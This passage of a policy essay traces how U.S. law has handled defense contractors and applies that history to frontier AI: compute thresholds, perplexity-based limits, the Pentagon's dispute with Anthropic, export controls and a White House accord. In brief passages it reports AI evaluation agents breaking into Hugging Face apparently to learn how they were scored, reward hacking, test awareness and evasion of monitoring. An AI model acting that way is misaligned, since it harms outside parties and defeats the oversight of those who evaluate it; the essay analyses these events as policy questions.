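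The division of responsibility between the government and its contractors also affects lawsuits. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from a Marine helicopter crash off Virginia in which the copilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of dangers that the company knew about and the government did not. Without the third condition, contractors would have an incentive to withhold what they knew about those dangers.

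Contractors can also get indemnity, a promise that the government will pay for losses beyond what their insurance covers. Public Law 85-804, from 1958, allows this for risks that a contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The protection does not apply if the company's top managers acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct. Congress had made a similar arrangement for civilian nuclear power in 1957, because utilities would not build reactors without a limit on their liability for accidents.

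Aldrich found that railroads became much more careful once a worker's death was expensive. Indemnifying contractors weakens that incentive. Defenders of indemnity usually argue that no insurer will cover hazardous defense work and no sensible company would do it unprotected, which is probably true of missile fuel. But the government then has to make up for the weaker incentive with its own specifications and inspectors, and it may be judging what is safe while it is also a customer in a hurry.

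### Orders a company can't refuse

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, after the Korean War began. The act let the President put military orders ahead of civilian ones, requisition materials and equipment, and control prices and wages, whether or not the firms affected wanted defense work.

In 1952 President Harry Truman went beyond these powers. Steelworkers were about to strike over pay, and the companies would not raise wages without a price increase that the government thought too large. On April 8, hours before the strike, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea. The companies sued.

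The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on June 2, 1952. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them. Black also pointed out that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. The government returned the mills, and the strike lasted 53 days.

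Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. He put the seizure of the mills in the last group. Congress could have authorized the seizure, so the ruling did not protect steel companies from government control as such. In *Greene*, seven years later, the justices similarly asked who had authorized the security program before asking whether it was fair.

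Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition, wage and price powers lapse in 1953, but it has repeatedly renewed the power to set priorities. Suppose a factory has promised an oil company 100 valves by June, and the Navy then places a priority order for 100 valves by the same date. If the factory can make only 100, the Navy gets them, and the act protects the factory if the oil company sues over the delay. The factory can't charge the Navy more than it would charge an ordinary customer for a comparable order. Willfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. But Commerce Department regulations let a company turn down a priority order for something it does not supply.

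## Numerical thresholds in AI law, 2023 to 2026

The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used that power in Executive Order 14110, which required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report its training plans, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, since such models might help someone design a pathogen. Critics doubted that a law for supplying the armed forces could authorize these reporting requirements. No court settled the question before President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

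California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to decide which AI models count as frontier models, the same threshold as the 2023 federal executive order, which has since been revoked. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that chips perform to train a model. A developer can estimate it without counting:

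training compute = number of chips × operations per second × seconds.

Suppose a lab runs 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2023. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives

20,000 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

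This training run would cross the European line on its fifteenth day. It would take about 145 days to reach the American one.

The main argument for using compute is that a regulator can know it early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written partly by staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for safety rules for models that could turn out to be dangerous, including untested ones. It suggested "some very large amount of computational resources" as an initial way to find such models, but warned that its definition was too imprecise for a regulation and that better data and algorithms could also produce a leading model. Lawmakers adopted the compute criterion anyway, probably because nothing else was as easy to write down.

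### Who falls under each law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as how many businesses rely on it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

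California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists the contents, which include the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*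 (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Under these two tests, a lab with no revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must produce the report but not the framework. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations does not have to produce either.

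California left independent audits out of its law. An earlier draft would have required them only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois took up the idea with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

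The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but the state later switched to California's revenue test. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that New York has opened registration for large developers. Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation.

| Rule | Who falls under it | In force | Main duties |
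|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report training, security and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵, or of models the Commission designates | Since August 2025 | Test models, reduce risks, prevent theft, report serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Since January 2026 | Transparency reports, published framework, incident reports within 15 days |
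| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same two numbers | From January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | Independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

A cable company has two hours to report a large telephone outage to the FCC, so even New York's 72-hour deadline is generous by comparison. But a telephone company knows at once that its lines are down, while a lab may need days to work out whether a model's odd behavior was an accident, a test artifact or something worse.

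### Strong models below the line

A compute threshold works only as long as the most capable models also take the most compute, and two developments have weakened that link.

The first is more efficient training. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which the research institute Epoch AI calls software efficiency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the improvement at around 400 percent a year. If that means a fourfold gain, a capability that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations this year will take 4 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. A model trained this year would be above both thresholds, and an equally capable one trained two years later would be exactly at the lower threshold.

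The other development is reinforcement learning. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then let it attempt tasks and reward it for good results, such as code that passes its tests. From 2024 they relied much more on this second stage to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Ball notes that many thresholds written before these models would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the organization's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. The timing alone doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the acceleration.

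On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The disclosure showed how far the link between training compute and capability had weakened. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting that stage would not put these models over the threshold. A reply to the post adds that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

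Anthropic remains a frontier developer in California if even one of its models is above 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model below that threshold would not need one, however capable it was. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶, even if it put no limit on its own pace of research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data, and a threshold that counts a single run misses most of that compute.

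Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training-compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That burden on Anthropic makes the proposal more credible, although the change would also bring smaller competitors under the rules. If training efficiency improves fourfold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about twenty months of gains.

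Ball worries more about the opposite error. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed line eventually catches small firms that train ordinary models and can't afford to comply. Both errors can happen at once, with a small firm's mediocre model above the line and a leading lab's best model below it. Iowa could keep its railroad earnings classes for almost forty years, but a compute threshold starts to misclassify models within two or three. California's law partly anticipates this by requiring a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions.

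### The model, its capabilities or the company

One alternative is to measure what a model can do. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testing for that ability addresses it more directly than counting the operations used in training. But a lab can run the test only once the model exists, and by then its staff may already be using it. Tests also become less informative over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

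Ball would regulate the company. A developer may change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, almost every week, and future models may keep learning while people use them. This makes it hard to say which version a law covers, whereas the company stays recognizable. Rules for the company could cover its research practices, its security and all its models, including those it uses only internally. Ball also thinks AI services are becoming a kind of infrastructure, which needs continuous supervision more than a check before each release.

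In a later paper, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested using a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger. Unlike a revenue test, this would cover a lab that raises billions from investors and trains a dangerous model before it sells anything.

The strongest objection is that the danger isn't confined to large companies. A small firm can modify an open-weight model or wait until the same capability is cheap. Ball accepts that capabilities spread and estimates that one available today will cost about a tenth as much within a year. The reply is that governing the frontier shows society what many others will soon have. That is a good reason to start with the largest companies, but this approach gives a government only about a year to prepare and leaves small firms unregulated once they have the same capability.

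Spending is also easier to rearrange than the number of chips used and days they ran. A company could book research as product development or move it to a partner, so a statute would have to define research carefully and combine affiliates' spending, as California combines their revenue. A broad definition would cover large firms whose AI research poses little danger, such as one that spends heavily on recommending videos.

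Inspecting a company is harder than checking a single number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, but the estimate relied on ratings by Claude models. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An official inspector could see that evidence, though the public still could not.

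California's law already mixes the approaches: it covers a company because of its model and sets the company's obligations according to its revenue. The bills pending in Congress also combine rules for developers with tests of their models. I suspect most legislatures will end up with some mixture, because each measure fails in different cases.

### A limit based on prediction

Lawmakers had used thresholds to decide who owes duties. On November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of threshold. He wanted developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

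Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token (a word or part of one), the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and the perplexity is eᴸ. A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 would have a loss of (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04 and a perplexity of about 2.8. Roughly speaking, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

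OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. Its loss on internal code kept out of training fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects the next jump in abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, possibly in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

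Unlike compute, the measure reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. It also doesn't saturate the way most benchmarks do, and a lab can take it before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on November 30 with a wider call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

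Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own losses, which run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Compared directly with OpenAI's figures, these would put Anthropic's first model far ahead of OpenAI's latest one, which is absurd. The figures aren't comparable because each lab tests on its own code, and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in how labs split text into tokens also change the score. A shared limit would need a shared test, and someone would have to keep the test text secret from every lab, since a model trained on it would score far too well.

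Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons against basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table shows OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
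| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. The same data help answer the question Epoch's timeline left open. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, so the later gain must have come from something other than lower loss.

Kaplan also argued that the number would be easy to game. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a lab could adjust the last stage of pretraining to make its score look worse at almost no cost. By contrast, making a finished model look weaker would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

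The third objection is that capping pretraining would push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's evidence is an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which lower scores mean less misbehavior. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior. A serious counterargument from Pachocki's side is that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, which leaves people less to monitor. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat harder to read.

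Kaplan's first two objections, on gaming and reinforcement learning, look right to me, but the safety argument rests on four data points. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the abilities of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI performs. Several measures would be harder for a lab to game than one, but they would also be much harder to write into a statute than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

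## Washington and the frontier labs in 2026

In 2026, federal officials mostly dealt with frontier AI companies by name. Congress passed no statute on frontier AI, and the executive branch set no public threshold like those in California's and New York's laws, which let a lab tell from its compute and revenue whether the rules cover it. The executive branch relied on older laws about government purchasing and exports, an executive order and a signed accord. It first singled out Anthropic, in a dispute over two contract clauses.

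### Two restrictions on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a relationship that at first showed no sign of trouble. The Defense Department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

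The military's version of Claude had a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

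In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include such a term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that fire on their own, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

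The department answered that a seller should not decide how the armed forces use what they have lawfully bought. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders can't make plans that depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

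Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

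Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others began cutting off access within days. Anthropic received formal notice of the supply chain designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page justification for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

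A railroad that a legislature designates a common carrier has to serve, whereas a supply chain designation shuts a company out of government work and imposes no duties on it. Anthropic's designation was the penalty for refusing the "all lawful uses" term, which resembled a carrier's duty to accept all lawful business, except that Anthropic would have owed it to a single customer.

### The 2010 law and the 2018 law

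Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and each sends its challenges to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9.

Congress passed the first statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it worried that foreign suppliers might hide flaws in military computer systems. It lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain to Congress which ones the department considered. The department's regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk.

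The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth made his determination under it on March 3, citing 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Its definition of supply chain risk is wider than the first statute's, because the harm may come from "any person" and the list of harmful acts ends with the general word "manipulate".

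On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under the 2010 law. She held that Congress had aimed that law at covert acts and hacking, which do not include openly insisting on a contract term. The government had also retreated from its main technical claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By then, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press.

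Lin found the procedure defective too. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than the under secretary for intelligence. The letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a hearing before acting. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic and admitted that no statute authorized it. Lin set aside the designation, that ban and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive, but stressed that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes.

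Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a supplier can "manipulate" a product even with good intentions. Anthropic may be unable to access an installed model, but it decides through training how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the majority cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions stopped it from doing what government users asked.

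| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage and other subversion | Also "manipulation", with no bad motive needed (majority's reading) |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |
| Next step | Ninth Circuit appeal | Anthropic's petition for rehearing |

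The wording explains much of the difference, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. It doesn't explain the disagreement over the Constitution. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Part of the gap arises because Lin also reviewed the president's directive and the ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond choosing a supplier and are easier to read as punishment. But she held the formal designation unlawful as well, so the two rulings do conflict.

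The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before the department acted. Lin saw no urgency that excused skipping one. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed justified acting first, and noted that the department sent its supporting materials on March 19, let Anthropic respond and declined to reverse its decision on June 3. William Greene, the engineer whom the Navy shut out in 1953, won at the Supreme Court because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized the procedure used against him. Congress had authorized exclusions under both supply chain laws, so Anthropic had to argue instead about what those laws meant.

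### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" at oral argument in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her opinion, she read "manipulate" in light of neighboring words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

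The majority's reading could extend to a drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports. The maker has designed the product to deny a function that the buyer might want, and it will decide what the next version blocks. Under the majority's reading, that seems to count as manipulation, although nobody would call the company a saboteur. Henderson's reading also has a difficulty. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and a court has to give the change some meaning. Congress may have meant to cover saboteurs who are not foreign enemies, which would leave her reading of "manipulate" intact.

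The majority's strongest point is that a buyer of AI models depends on a supplier that retrains its product every few months, whereas conventional software stays the same until someone updates it. But this is true of every frontier lab, as the government admitted in the California case, so it is a better argument for testing each new version, which the department and its contractors already did, than for excluding one company.

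### What the rulings leave in force

Because Anthropic won only one of its two cases, the military exclusion remains. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advises contractors that both laws cover work on federal contracts, not purely commercial use. A company that builds logistics software for the Army may not use Claude in that work, but it can still use Claude to write its advertisements. If it discovers that it has used Claude in the Army work, it must report this within three business days and plan how to limit the risk. The 2018 law allows exclusion across the whole government, but Hegseth applied it only to his own department's contracts.

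Both sides have appealed. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. The government had already appealed Lin's March 26 preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, and that appeal was still pending in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department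 of War*.

Congress could settle the question sooner. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in July a defense bill contained language that would bar designating an American company for declining contract terms. The ban would help Anthropic only if it also covered designations under the 2018 law, under which the Pentagon won.

In April, while the case was under way, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supply during a conflict. The financial harm would weigh more if the lost business were most of a company's income. A large lab with millions of commercial customers can afford to refuse a term and sue over the consequences, but a small defense supplier probably can't.

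### An order, then a directive

While the lawsuits continued, Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in early June. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected on June 8 that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial review.

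On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two models that Anthropic had already made available, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

The directive covered access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. This follows an old principle of export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Ohio counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country. Defense contractors can comply because they can check each worker's citizenship. A company offering a public AI service usually knows little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. If it had 3 million users in the United States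 and one in fifteen were not a citizen, it would have to identify those 200,000 people or ask all 3 million for proof of citizenship. Anthropic instead withdrew both models for everyone.

The government cited national security as its reason for the restrictions, which it eased in two steps and lifted after 18 days. On June 26 it wrote to Anthropic, allowing it to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the limits on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after reviewing the national security concerns and working with Anthropic, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

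For those 18 days, federal officials decided who could use a commercial product. The government acted because of a dangerous capability, as it had with nuclear weapons in 1946. But the Atomic Energy Act defined what counted as secret, and companies could read the definition. The June directive applied to two named models, so other labs could not tell from it how capable their own models had to be before officials restricted access to them too.

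A company also has less recourse against an export control than against a supply chain designation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review. Anthropic could get two courts to examine whether the Pentagon had good reasons to exclude it, but a lab challenging an export control would mostly have to rely on constitutional arguments. Its lawsuit would probably outlast the restriction.

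Federal policy toward Anthropic was also inconsistent. The Pentagon was telling a court that the company was too untrustworthy to supply the military, yet the National Security Agency had begun using an earlier Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited. The export directive makes sense only if the newer models were valuable enough to keep from foreigners. A product can be both valuable and risky, but Lin treated the government's continued interest in working with Anthropic as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage.

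### Is this licensing?

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, the day the government first eased the restrictions on Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model to a limited group of customers. The government had not issued OpenAI a directive, but the company had just seen how one affected its competitor Anthropic.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. A developer shows its model to the government, which may ask for a delay or a narrower release, and a developer that refuses knows the government can turn to export controls. On that description, the arrangement is "voluntary" mainly in the sense that the government makes a request before using those controls.

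The case against the label is that the order disclaims licensing and sets no penalty for declining. Up to 30 days of early access also gives the government far less control than the Interstate Commerce Commission had over railroads after 1920, when a company needed its permission to build or close a line. And two episodes in a single month are thin evidence of a system.

Even so, the disagreement is partly about what a license is. In the older cases, licensing bound the government as well as the company. Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a qualified applicant, and a steamboat owner whose boilers passed inspection could expect a license. The June framework gives developers no comparable assurance, because the administration has not published it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that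 joins may also show its models to foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

Publishing a list of dangerous abilities, with the tests that reveal them, could help people misuse a model. The Federal Communications Commission accepted a similar argument for secrecy when it made telephone outage reports confidential, but it kept the reporting rule public. The administration could likewise publish which models the framework covers and how long a review may take while keeping its test results confidential.

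The one advantage of informal control is speed. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its restrictions in less time than most agencies need to draft a proposed rule. An official can also drop a request that proves unnecessary, whereas Iowa's railroad classes stayed in force for almost forty years. But a lab with good relations in Washington may get easier terms than one without, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

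### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

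The break-in is the closest thing frontier AI has had to the accidents that led to safety laws in other industries. Unlike a forecast or a test score, it harmed an outside company, and investigators could examine what the agents did. But accidents don't always lead to laws. Congress passed a safety law within three months of the *Moselle* steamboat explosion in 1838, but passed none after the deadly Ashtabula bridge collapse of 1876. By those standards, a break-in at a software company is a weak trigger for legislation, however worrying it is as a sign of what agents might do.

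The California suit could matter even without a new statute. Railroads became more careful once a worker's death was expensive, even about hazards that no law mentioned. If OpenAI has to pay for what its agents did, every lab will have a financial reason to contain its own. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the award and on whether the court agrees that the attack was foreseeable. Even if the court decides it was not, other labs could hardly claim that the next such attack was unforeseeable.

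### The accord

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The name is broader than it sounds, because an order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, without changing the legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*, November 2026).

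The first deadlines were set on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the standards are finished. They can use the time to learn how each company works, but they can't yet say whether it complies. The companies will also choose and pay them. Steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the 1838 law, and many inspections were perfunctory until Congress prescribed an exact boiler test in 1852. Standards specific enough for an auditor to fail a company would help more than changing who pays.

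The accord has no numerical threshold because it applies only to the companies that signed it. This avoids the problem of a compute threshold that misses the strongest models, and it allowed the accord to include Nvidia, which is best known for making chips. It also means that a new lab could overtake all six signatories and have no obligations under the accord until it signed.

AT&T made a similar bargain in 1913. Its promises to the attorney general also rested on the threat of a lawsuit, not on a statute or court order, and the Justice Department began allowing exceptions within a year. The White House showed in February and June that it can make stronger threats than the attorney general could in 1913. But a promise to one administration lasts only as long as officials want to enforce it, and neither the public nor a competitor can sue to make a company keep it.

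## Would common carrier or utility status fit frontier labs?

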